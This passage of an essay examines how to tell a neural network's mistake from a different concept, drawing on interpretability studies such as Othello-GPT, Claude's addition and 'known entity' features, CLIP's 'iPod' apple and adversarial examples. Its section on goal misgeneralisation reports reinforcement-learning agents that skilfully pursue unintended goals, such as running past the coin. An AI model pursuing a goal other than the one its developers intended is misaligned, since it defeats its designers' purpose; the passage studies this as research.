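Developers then train the model further, often to give answers that people prefer. The same sentence might now count against it. Harding notes that the two stages have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt stabilises a function at all. She also mentions Mollo and Millière's suggestion that the later stage gives models tasks that involve the world. If so, a false answer to a factual question could be a failure by the standards of the model's own training. But a feature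 formed in the first stage may survive the second almost unchanged, and it isn't obvious which stage then determines its content.

### Swampman

In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a theory that bases functions on history, none of his states has a function. If content depends on function, he can't mistake a cow for a horse, because he can't represent either. Davidson denied that Swampman had thoughts.

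Many people find this hard to accept. If Swampman walks into a glass door, the obvious explanation is that he thought the way was clear, and we would say the same about Davidson.

The corresponding network would have weights that came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained classifier. It would give the same answers as the classifier and fail on the same photographs, and an engineer would debug both in the same way. Someone who holds a historical theory could say that such a coincidence is too improbable to matter. An ordinary copy isn't a counterexample either, because its weights come from a trained network.

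A more practical difficulty is that researchers often receive a network's weights without a full record of its training, so they can't consult its history. They can still find out how the network uses a feature, and on some theories this use gives the feature its content. On those theories, Swampman's states could also have content, because his brain uses them just as Davidson's did.

### Harding's three conditions

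Harding proposes that a pattern of activity represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** the activity carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible for the activity on a particular input to misrepresent the property.

She treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. She aims to make them testable, whatever theory of representation a researcher prefers.

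A probe tests whether a network's activations carry information about a property Z. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations. If the probe predicts Z on new inputs with an average cross-entropy loss ℓ, which measures the remaining uncertainty plus the probe's error, then the activations carry at least H(Z) − ℓ of information about Z. For example, if half the photographs show horses, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a photograph shows a horse.

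To test whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher removes it and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. Harding considers BERT, an older language model, filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it does so because it uses information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, removing that information should make the two verbs roughly equally likely.

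The removal must not change anything else, which is difficult because the same activations may also carry information about the structure of the sentence. We also don't know how the later layers read the information. Harding therefore requires that the removal reduce what every plausible successful probe can recover. Deciding which probes are plausible is an open problem.

Her example of misrepresentation is a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. The model may do this because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Its activity on that word would then be incorrect because it leads the later layers to process a noun as a verb. A researcher could test this explanation by changing the activity to the kind usually found on nouns. If the model then accepted the sentence, the explanation would be more plausible.

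Some researchers would drop the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, so we don't need the possibility of error to tell whether a state represents. It adds that tying representation to a particular task makes it less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers the condition redundant for its own purposes. These positions are reasonable if the question is whether a feature represents anything. They help less with the cow, because the feature's response is a mistake if its content is "horse" but not if its content is "horse or cow at night".

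The first two conditions don't settle this either, since the feature carries information about both categories and the network could use either kind. We learn more from how the network uses the feature. If its activity leads the later layers to tag the cow "horse", that supports the label "horse". If it leads only to the tag "farm animal", the wider label suits it just as well. Harding also lets the researcher stipulate the task, so the standard of correctness still comes partly from the researcher unless we have an independent reason to choose a task.

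### A network that almost implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction gives a more exact account of what a network does with its features. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a test used on children and chimpanzees. Each problem shows two shapes and two faces. The shapes may be the same or different, and so may the expressions on the faces. The task is to say whether the relation between the shapes matches the relation between the faces. A simple algorithm for this has three variables:

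B₁ = 1 if the shapes are the same, and 0 if they differ
B₂ = 1 if the expressions are the same, and 0 if they differ
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

A network implements this algorithm if changing its activity has the effects that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues express the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we make a change *i* to the network *L*, run it, and use τ to translate its activations into values of the algorithm's variables. On the right, we make the corresponding change ω(i) to the algorithm *H* and run that. The results must match for every change in the chosen set.

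Suppose the shapes are different and both faces are smiling. Then B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and the correct answer is C = 0. We then replace the part of the network's activity that corresponds to B₂ with activity recorded when the expressions differed. According to the algorithm, B₂ becomes 0 and the answer changes to C = 1. If the network's answer changes too, this is evidence that it implements the algorithm.

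In a small network built by hand, two neurons could play the role of B₁:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Here x₁ and x₂ are numbers that stand for the two shapes. If the shapes are the same, both neurons have an activation of 0, and otherwise one of them is positive. So B₁ is 1 exactly when h₁ and h₂ are equal. In trained networks, neurons usually match variables less clearly. Geiger and his colleagues had earlier studied a network that had learned this task. They couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the variables, but they could match the variables to directions after rotating the space of activations.

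B₂ meets Harding's three conditions. It carries information about the faces, the answer depends on it, and it can misrepresent the faces, as it did when we set it to 0 although both were smiling. The corresponding activity in the network inherits its content from B₂. This account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, so it explains only the content of the features between them.

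A trained network may follow the algorithm only approximately. Suppose it works well except when it is shown a smile next to a smirk. That pair puts it in the state it is usually in when two expressions match, so it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresented the faces, but we could also write a second algorithm in which B₂ is 1 for a smile and a smirk as well as for matching expressions. The second algorithm fits the network perfectly, and under it the feature's value is correct.

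Geiger and colleagues recognise this problem. They say that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some algorithms to others that describe the network more accurately, and they suggest two reasons for doing so. First, the larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. Second, simpler algorithms may better predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child has learned the general algorithm, we would expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces.

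Wanting to predict a feature's activity is a good reason to ignore an isolated exception, which doesn't help us predict how the feature will respond to unfamiliar faces. It is a weaker reason to ignore a systematic exception. The label "horse or cow at night" could well predict better than "horse", because only the longer label implies that the feature will be active on the next cow at night.

Correction would be better evidence. Suppose a network processes a video in which the animal walks into the light. If the horse feature becomes inactive and the network also changes its description of the earlier frames, we have some reason to say that it made a mistake and corrected it. A classifier given a single photograph can't revise its answer in this way. We could train it further and see whether the activity disappears, but the result would depend on our label, since training would strengthen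 the activity if we labeled the cow "horse". Besides, several different algorithms may fit the same network exactly, and others may fit it approximately.

### Labels for untrained networks

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, starts out with random weights. Training has not yet selected any of its features, and its output is useless. Both the historical account and the account by use suggest that its features represent little or nothing. Even so, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on its activity and use a language model to label the results.

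Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared trained models with the same models before training, and with models given new random weights of about the same size as the trained weights. As a control, they took a trained model but replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word occurred.

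They trained separate autoencoders for different layers and sampled 100 features from each. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge which marked words in a text had activated the feature. In many settings, the labels for the random transformers scored about as well as those for the trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. The random and trained scores were most similar in larger models, and random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly.

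Many of the random transformers' features responded to a single word. One was active on "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, patient simulators or running shoes, but its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described people or things with authority over something, when "the word 'Stark'" would have been more accurate.

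These features are possible because a random network can preserve patterns in its input. If a word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, it can leave a recognisable trace in later layers even when the network is untrained. The autoencoder finds this trace because it has been trained, though only to reconstruct the transformer's activity. We can say the trace carries information about the word, but the transformer has not been trained to use it.

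Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores didn't show. In later layers of the trained models, features tended to respond to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had labels that scored well. Random models had mostly single-word features at every depth. The researchers tested only one family of models, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. But a good score for a label is not enough to show that training gave a feature a function.

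### Plural nouns and the verbs that follow them

Even in a trained network, a feature may carry information that the network doesn't use for the task we have in mind. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studied how the Pythia model with 70 million weights chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "the men in the park", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

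Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on plural nouns, and then changed those features by hand. Removing the relevant plural features from plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to singular subjects made it produce plural verbs. Features for singular nouns worked less well. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats a noun without the mark as singular. They got similar results with two larger models.

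They also found more features that were active on plural nouns than features that affected the verb when altered. An interpreter who looked only at inputs could label all of the first group "plural noun". But if a feature that doesn't affect the verb became active on "the man", the model might still write "is", and the feature's activity wouldn't explain any agreement mistake. The feature might still help the model choose between "he" and "they" later on, which the test could miss because it only covers the behaviour the researcher measures.

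In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) start from a feature's effects instead. They compare the feature's direction with the model's weights to predict which tokens it makes more likely, then remove the feature to check. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they paired features that had a coherent set of predicted tokens with others of similar strength from the same layer. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the feature with the coherent set had a larger effect on the score of its predicted token.

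Their results also complicate the choice of label. In Llama, features in early layers tended to recognise input tokens, while features in late layers tended to predict output tokens. Suppose a late feature makes the word "cold" more likely. It might represent that something is cold, or it might work more like an instruction to write "cold". If the weather in the text is warm, the first label implies that the feature made a mistake, but the second doesn't, because an instruction can be unsuitable but not false.

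### Judging a feature by its predictions

On another definition of error, activity is mistaken only if it leads the system to make a wrong prediction. Suppose you see a cow in the dark. You are wrong if you confidently expect to see a horse when someone turns on a light, but not if you expect either a horse or a cow. In the second case, "horse or cow at night" may be a fair description of your category.

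Researchers could test this by showing a video-generating network the dark animal, making the light come on, and looking at what the network generates next. If it produces a mane and a horse's head, and these disappear when the researchers suppress the horse feature, then the feature has led the network to predict a horse. The test doesn't need a record of training, so it would also work for Swampman. It also compares the network's prediction with what the camera recorded, so the standard doesn't depend on how someone tagged the cow.

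However, a mistake doesn't always produce a wrong prediction. If nobody turns on the light, the next frame will be dark whether the animal is a horse or a cow, and the network may predict it perfectly. It is more plausible to say that the feature is mistaken if it *would* have led to a wrong prediction in the light, but then we have to decide which hypothetical situations count. A bright light might make the network recognise the cow before it made any wrong prediction.

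It is also hard to say when a probabilistic prediction is wrong. Suppose a network gives a 95% probability of a horse whenever it sees a certain dark outline, and 95% of such outlines are horses. Its predictions are well calibrated, and it has done as well as the evidence allows on the other 5%. We would still usually say that it mistook the other 5% for horses. But calling the prediction wrong requires a threshold at which a probability counts as a commitment, and a network may have no such threshold.

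The accuracy of a language model's next-token prediction can be weak evidence of whether a particular feature was right. A model may correctly represent that a physicist is writing, predict that she will call the earth round, and be wrong because she is joking. It may also correctly predict "flat" in a flat-earth newsletter, whatever it represents about the earth. The proposal works best when the system predicts the very thing that the feature is supposed to represent, as in the video example.

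### Running past the coin

The same uncertainty can arise about a whole system's goal. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

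The agent reached the end without achieving the goal its designers intended. This is an example of "goal misgeneralisation", in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers didn't want. A follower of Shea might say that the agent's task was to reach the coin, because the reward depended on the coin. But the behaviour that training stabilised also reached the end, and the two goals always coincided in training.

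Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. These agents missed the coin much less often. This shows how developers can avoid the problem, but it doesn't establish which goal the original agent had, since agents trained differently may have different goals.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose behaviour gives us more evidence about its goal than the CoinRun agent's does. It learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it kept following despite repeated penalties that it could observe. If it had been trying to visit the spheres in the correct order, and had learned to use penalties as evidence, we would expect it to change course. Its persistence is therefore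 some reason to think that its goal was to follow its partner. The CoinRun agent received no penalty for passing the coin, so its failure to turn back doesn't give us similar evidence.

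## Telling a mistake from a different concept: cases from trained networks

The agent that kept following its partner was easier to interpret than the CoinRun agent because researchers could see how it responded to penalties. We can look for similar evidence about features. In the table below, an exception is any input on which a feature's activity doesn't match its label, such as a cow at night that activates the horse feature.

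| What to check | Favours a mistake | Favours a different concept |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of the exceptions | scattered, with nothing in common | all of one kind |
| A simple rival label | none fits, or the one that fits fails on new inputs | removes the exceptions and predicts new cases |
| Later computation | treats the exception as an ordinary case and goes wrong | treats the exception as an ordinary case and succeeds |
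| Better input or more context | the mismatch disappears | the mismatch remains |

Each of these tests can mislead. Mistakes are often systematic, as when someone doing addition always forgets to carry. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, says that models' failures with numbers "are not random; they are systematic and structural", but it still counts them as failures.

Overlap between features can also produce systematic exceptions unrelated to meaning. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a network that packs many features into one layer has to use directions that are not quite at right angles. Suppose the directions for "horse" and "tax" meet at 85 degrees. An activity of 10 along the tax direction then adds 10 × cos 85°, or about 0.9, to the horse feature. The horse feature would be slightly active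 on every text about tax, but this would not show that the network has a category of horses and taxes. Later layers can filter out activity this weak.

A simple rival label is better evidence of a different concept if the researcher writes it down before looking at new inputs. Otherwise it may only describe the exceptions that suggested it. Even if the label correctly predicts how the feature responds to new inputs, the feature could still be making a regular mistake, so the test is most useful for ruling out labels that only list accidental exceptions.

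Later computation is easy to misread, because the network may treat a cow like a horse whether it has made a mistake or has a different concept. The difference lies in whether that treatment suits the cow. Predicting a mane would be wrong, but predicting a large animal that eats grass would not.

Improving the input usually helps to expose a mistake, but it can also change the input so that it no longer fits a wider category. If the horse feature stops activating when we brighten the photograph of a cow, the network may now be recognizing the cow correctly, or the feature's category may include both horses and dark-looking cows. Adding context has a similar drawback with language models, since it can change the question or lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

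### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and turn over any opposing discs they enclose. Othello-GPT, the network in which Kenneth Li and colleagues altered the tile on e4, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Their original paper, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), reported that non-linear probes could read the board from the network's activity, but linear probes did poorly. One could have concluded that the network represented only roughly which discs were black.

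In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. They trained linear probes to predict these labels and tested the probes on 1,000 games.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
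| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

For comparison, always choosing the likeliest state of each square at that point in a game was right 61.8% of the time.

A little algebra explains the first result. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *s* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc's owner, relative to the player about to move, is then

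m = c × s

If the network represents *m* along a direction, that direction means "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply *m* by *s*, which a linear probe can't do. The 75% figure is roughly what we would expect, because about half the squares are empty, averaged over a game, and a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 50% + 25%.

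Suppose an interpreter had studied the "mine" direction only in positions where Black was about to move, and had labelled it "black". The label would be correct in all those positions but wrong about every disc whenever White was about to move. These exceptions are completely systematic, and relabelling the direction "mine" removes them all.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's representation of the board by adding their directions to its activity, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the change and 0.10 with it. This is good evidence that the network uses the directions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer version of the network also represented the board linearly but did not use this information to predict moves.

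However, the intervention does little to distinguish between the two labels. The earlier method, based on the non-linear probe for black and white, did almost as well, leaving 0.12 errors. Within a single position, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning one of "my" discs into one of "yours". The evidence for "mine" is that the same direction works on both players' turns.

This case is a difference of concept, not a mistake by the network. The difference is mild, because we understand "mine" and "theirs" and researchers just hadn't tried them. Nanda and colleagues take it as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

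Another set of mismatches in the same network is harder to judge. Towards the end of a game, the probes become less accurate, and the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one from which the whole board can be read correctly. Nanda and colleagues don't know whether the network has difficulty computing the late board or doesn't need all of it. Changing the represented board state still changed the network's moves in the second half of the game, which is some reason to count wrong values there as mistakes. But if the wrong squares don't affect which moves are legal, the network may no longer be representing them, so the case remains undecided.

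### A sum hidden in a citation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model with 30 million features, traced how the features affected each other, and checked the results by changing activity in the original model.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, some features estimate that the answer is near 92 while others compute its last digit. One last-digit feature, labeled "6 + 9", is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit together give 95. Researchers mapped these features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the label was well supported.

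The same feature was also active on ordinary text with no visible sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication, and a table of astronomical measurements. An interpreter could easily have called these false alarms, or decided that the feature had several unrelated meanings.

In fact, the model had numbers to add in both places. Volume 1 of *Polymer* appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. In the astronomical table, a measurement began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45.

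Lindsey and colleagues tested the citation case by replacing the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9". The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. Later computation therefore handles the citation as an ordinary sum, which gives the right year. This would be hard to explain if the feature had been active by mistake.

The network made no mistake with the citation, and its concept needn't differ from ours. The label was right, but the interpreter could fail to see that it applied. This possibility is easy to overlook when sorting mismatches into errors, wider categories and wrong labels. The equivalent in the horse example would be discovering that the animal in the dark photograph was a horse after all.

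The verdict doesn't extend to everything that activates the feature. Lindsey and colleagues say only that there is *often* a reason to expect a 5 when it is active. In a table of business costs, they describe the entry $35,820 as an increase of $8,970 from $26,880. But those two numbers add up to $35,850, so it is less clear what the model was adding there, if anything. They also acknowledge that their case studies are successes, and that their tracing method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

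They also found that later layers can use the result of a sum in different ways. When Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering "9", but they also feed into the calculation of 27. So a difference in how later layers use features doesn't always mean a difference in content.

### Recognising a name and knowing an answer

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at why Claude sometimes makes things up. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude answered that it couldn't find a definite record of him. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

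Claude has a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for known people and known answers suppress them. Jordan's name activates these "known" features, so Claude answers, but Batkin's name doesn't. When the researchers activated the "known" features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

The researchers then asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Anthropic's blog post on this work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, calls such cases misfires.

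The answer was certainly wrong. It is less obvious that a feature misfired, because that depends on what the feature stands for:

- If it stands for "I recognise this name", it was correctly active, since the model does associate Karpathy with deep learning. The mistake came later, when the model treated recognition as a reason to answer.
- If it stands for "I know the answer to this question", and the model did not know any of Karpathy's papers, it was active in error.
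- If the model did know one of his papers but produced the wrong title, even "I know the answer" was correct, and the mistake was in recalling it.

The word "misfire" makes the most sense if we judge the whole mechanism by its function. Developers train the model to decline when it doesn't know, and the mechanism failed to make it decline. We can't tell from this which part failed, just as we can't tell from a fire spreading through a building whether the alarm or the sprinkler broke.

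Researchers could keep the name fixed and vary the question, asking the model for Karpathy's field, the title of one of his papers and the name of his first school. If a feature were equally active each time, "recognised name" would be the better label. If its activity rose and fell with how well the model could answer, with occasional exceptions, "known answer" would be better and the exceptions would look like errors. To check whether the model could reliably name a paper, they could ask for one many times and in different ways.

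The weak activity of the "known" features doesn't settle what they represent. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the strength of a feature for a particular person or thing often reflects how strongly the input evokes that person or thing, so moderate activity might be a correct response to a moderately familiar name. The interventions also leave room for doubt, since activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the effects required much stronger activity than the features normally have. So although Claude's answer was a mistake, the content of the "known" features remains undecided.

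### Why 9.11 might come after 9.8

Language models have often ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.8. Transluce, a research lab, investigated this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older Meta model, and found that features tied to Bible verses and dates were involved. This suggests a difference of concept. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September after 8 September, so the model might have been using an order that is correct for verses or dates.

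*Numeracy in Large Language Models* gives a simpler explanation. The model receives 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". It compares the last tokens, and 11 is greater than 9.

Both explanations amount to the rule "compare what follows the point as a whole number". A model that follows this simple rule should wrongly rank 9.10 above 9.9 but correctly rank 9.12 above 9.11. Answers that fit this pattern are good evidence that the model uses the rule, but it could be using the rule by mistake.

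Comparing a model's answers across contexts provides better evidence. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tested the same Llama model with the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The model was wrong every time in its official chat format and right every time in a simpler format with just "Q:" before the question. So the model can compare these two decimals correctly, but something about the chat format stops it from doing so.

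The model's answer is a mistake. If the model instead had a different concept of "bigger", we would have to say that its concept changed with the formatting. Even if the chat format makes the model take the numbers for verses or dates, which it then orders correctly, taking them that way is itself a mistake, because nothing in the question mentions verses or dates.

The result also makes it unlikely that tokens are the whole explanation, since both prompts contain the same two numbers. But according to the survey, a model can split the same number into different tokens depending on context, so a researcher would need to check that the tokens were the same in both prompts.

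It is unclear what the Bible features stand for. If they stand for Bible verses, they were active in error. But they may stand for a pair of numbers with a punctuation mark between them, a pattern common in Bible references that also correctly describes "9.11". To choose between these labels, a researcher could check whether the features are active on software versions and section numbers, and whether raising their activity makes the model write about scripture or only changes how it orders numbers.

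*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* reports a feature labelled "Length confusion - decimal length error". The label assumes that the feature represents confusion, but a feature can contribute to mistakes about the length of decimals without representing anything mistaken. It could correctly represent that 9.11 has more digits after the point than 9.8, while later layers wrongly treat the longer number as bigger.

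### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned pictures to score how well a text matches a picture. To use it as a classifier, a researcher gives it a picture and several possible descriptions, and takes the description with the highest score. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

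These exceptions are systematic, since labels with other words can have a similar effect. A simple alternative to "picture of an iPod" is "picture that has to do with iPods", which covers both the device and the written word. Better input probably wouldn't remove the response, because clearer handwriting should make the word easier to read and the confusion worse.

CLIP's training makes the wider label plausible. On the internet, a picture with the word "iPod" in it often has a caption about iPods, even if the device isn't visible. A feature that responded to both the word and the device would have helped CLIP match pictures to captions.

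The classifier's answer, "iPod", is wrong if the researcher wants to know what object is in the picture. But CLIP received only a list of descriptions, and its training never required it to separate the object from the writing on it. Much of the fault may lie in using it for a task that requires this separation.

Adding the description "an apple with a label that says iPod" to the list would help. If CLIP ranked this one highest, it would evidently have represented both the fruit and the word, and its earlier answer would have been a poor choice among poor options. If it still ranked "an iPod" highest, we would have more reason to say that it confused the word with the object. For the neurons that respond to both, the best verdict is that their content differs from the narrow label. The classification is a mistake by the standard of naming objects, but whether that is CLIP's own standard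 is undecided.

### Adversarial examples

Someone can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people don't notice, yet a network will classify it as a dog. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They look like especially clear cases of error, because the picture still plainly shows a cat.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these alterations exploit real patterns that help to classify ordinary pictures. They call the patterns "features", but they mean properties calculated from the picture, so "cues" is a clearer word here. Let *y* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let *f(x)* be the strength of a cue in picture *x*. The cue is useful if, on average over ordinary pictures,

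y × f(x) > 0

A cue is robust if its average stays above zero even when someone makes the most damaging small change to each picture. Suppose such a change can shift any cue by 0.5. An ear-shape cue with an average of 0.8 would fall to 0.3 and still point to the right animal. A faint texture with an average of 0.2 would fall to −0.3 and point to the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both cues, since both help with unaltered pictures.

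To test whether such faint cues exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a strange training set:

1. They took a picture, such as a cat, and chose another class for it, such as "dog".
2. They altered the picture slightly, so that a trained network classed it as a dog.
3. They labelled the altered picture "dog".
4. They trained a new network on many such pictures, then tested it on ordinary ones.

Almost every label in this set looks wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary pictures well. So the alterations must have contained cues that also appear in ordinary pictures and help to classify them.

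In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so all the cats might be labelled as dogs. The visible cues consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and a network that relied on them would have done badly on ordinary pictures. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions and again found that the networks learned something that carried over to ordinary pictures.

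The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied that some of these cues may be artefacts. An artefact can be a reliable sign of something and still mislead. For example, lens flare in a photograph is a good sign of a bright light nearby, but a viewer could mistake the flare for an object in the scene. Likewise, a cue could help a network classify dogs without being part of how dogs look.

Later papers disagree about how artificial the cues are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small parts of things we can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concludes that the cues alone are much less useful for learning representations when networks are trained without class labels. Both could be partly right, since a texture in a dog's fur might be real but help only with a particular task.

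There is also a second kind of adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit predictive cues at all, and from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs", and suggest a way of telling them apart. They train several copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, then calculate

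score = (change in the copies' output) ÷ (usual difference in output between the two classes)

If an altered cat has a score near 1, the alteration changes the copies' responses about as much as replacing the cat with a dog would. It has probably changed cues that any such network would learn. If the score is near 0, the alteration fooled the attacked network but barely changed the copies' responses, so it probably exploits a quirk of that network's weights.

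Crawford and colleagues then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered pictures, as they had done with the training pictures. About 95% of the pictures from a standard attack kept the wrong class, while about 86% of those designed to fool only the attacked network returned to the correct class. These changes don't make a picture clearer, and they don't change what it shows. A network with a stable category should therefore classify a cat the same way after it is moved slightly to the left.

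The adversarial bugs count as mistakes because they disappear under harmless changes, other networks don't share them, and no simple rival category seems to cover them.

When an alteration exploits a predictive cue, we need to distinguish detecting the cue from inferring what it predicts. Someone who sees smoke from a smoke machine and infers that there is a fire is still right about the smoke. Similarly, an early feature that responds to a faint texture may be correct when that texture is present, while a later feature that stands for dogs is wrong about the altered cat. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that the texture is a real sign of dogs, but not that "dog", for the network, means only having the texture.

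The network's answer would be correct if its category were "anything with enough dog-like cues". The human tags used in training favour "dog", but they don't rule out the wider category because the altered pictures were not in the training set, just as they don't rule it out for an unseen cow at night. The evidence best supports the view that the early feature correctly applies a different concept and that the final answer is a mistake. The content of the later features remains undecided.

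Crawford and colleagues found many adversarial bugs among the smallest successful alterations, while larger ones mostly exploited predictive cues. They think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, so some adversarial examples will result partly from a quirk of one network and partly from its response to something real in the picture.

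## Shared causes: whether meaning needs a common environment

Normally, a dog reflects light, a camera records the light as pixel values, and those values activate a network's first layer. An adversarial photograph of a cat can produce much the same activity without a dog. Philosophers call the dog the distal (far) cause of the activity and the pixels the proximal (near) cause. A feature that responds to the altered photograph misrepresents it if the feature stands for dogs, but represents it correctly if the feature stands for a pattern in the pixels.

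An account that bases content on causes therefore has to say which link in the causal chain determines the content. Davidson thought that nothing could settle this for a creature that had never interacted with another, because a second creature has to react to the same thing.

### The triangulation argument

Imagine a child who says "cow" whenever a cow walks past. Davidson's argument has four steps:

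1. In the most basic cases, what someone means by a word depends on what typically causes her to use it.
2. Many things typically cause the child to say "cow". Each time, light reaches her eyes and nerves fire. The cow's parents are also among the causes.
3. A teacher who is watching reacts to the cow too, and she and the child react to each other. The light in the child's eyes doesn't affect the teacher, but the cow affects them both. The word is about this common cause.
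4. The two can now disagree. If the child says "cow" in front of a horse and the teacher objects, there is room for a difference between seeming right and being right.

"Typically" matters in the first step because people sometimes say "There's a cow" when there isn't one. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, adds a second problem besides distance. Even if we know that a speaker is responding to something in the field, it might be the rabbit, its colour, its shape or its surface.

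Davidson gives the third step in *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991), which Ludwig (2011) quotes in *Triangulation Triangulated*. Each person traces a line outwards from the incoming stimuli, and the object is where the two lines cross. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* completes the triangle with a base, which is the two people's responses to each other.

The fourth step depends on Davidson's view that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be false. For example, someone who reaches into her pocket for a coin and is surprised to find nothing there realises that she was wrong. Davidson held that only communication could give anyone the idea that a belief can be false. On his view, if two deer run from the same wolf and react to each other, their reactions have a common cause, but the deer do not yet have a thought about wolves.

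*Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity* (James 2016) traces the argument to Davidson's long debate with Quine, who favoured the proximal cause. Davidson's best example against Quine is a man whose nerves respond to a warthog exactly as ours respond to a rabbit, and who says "Gavagai!" whenever a warthog trots by. If we match his nerve signals with ours, we translate the word as "rabbit" and he is wrong every time, whereas if we look at what is in front of him, we translate it as "warthog" and he is right.

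### What a second observer adds

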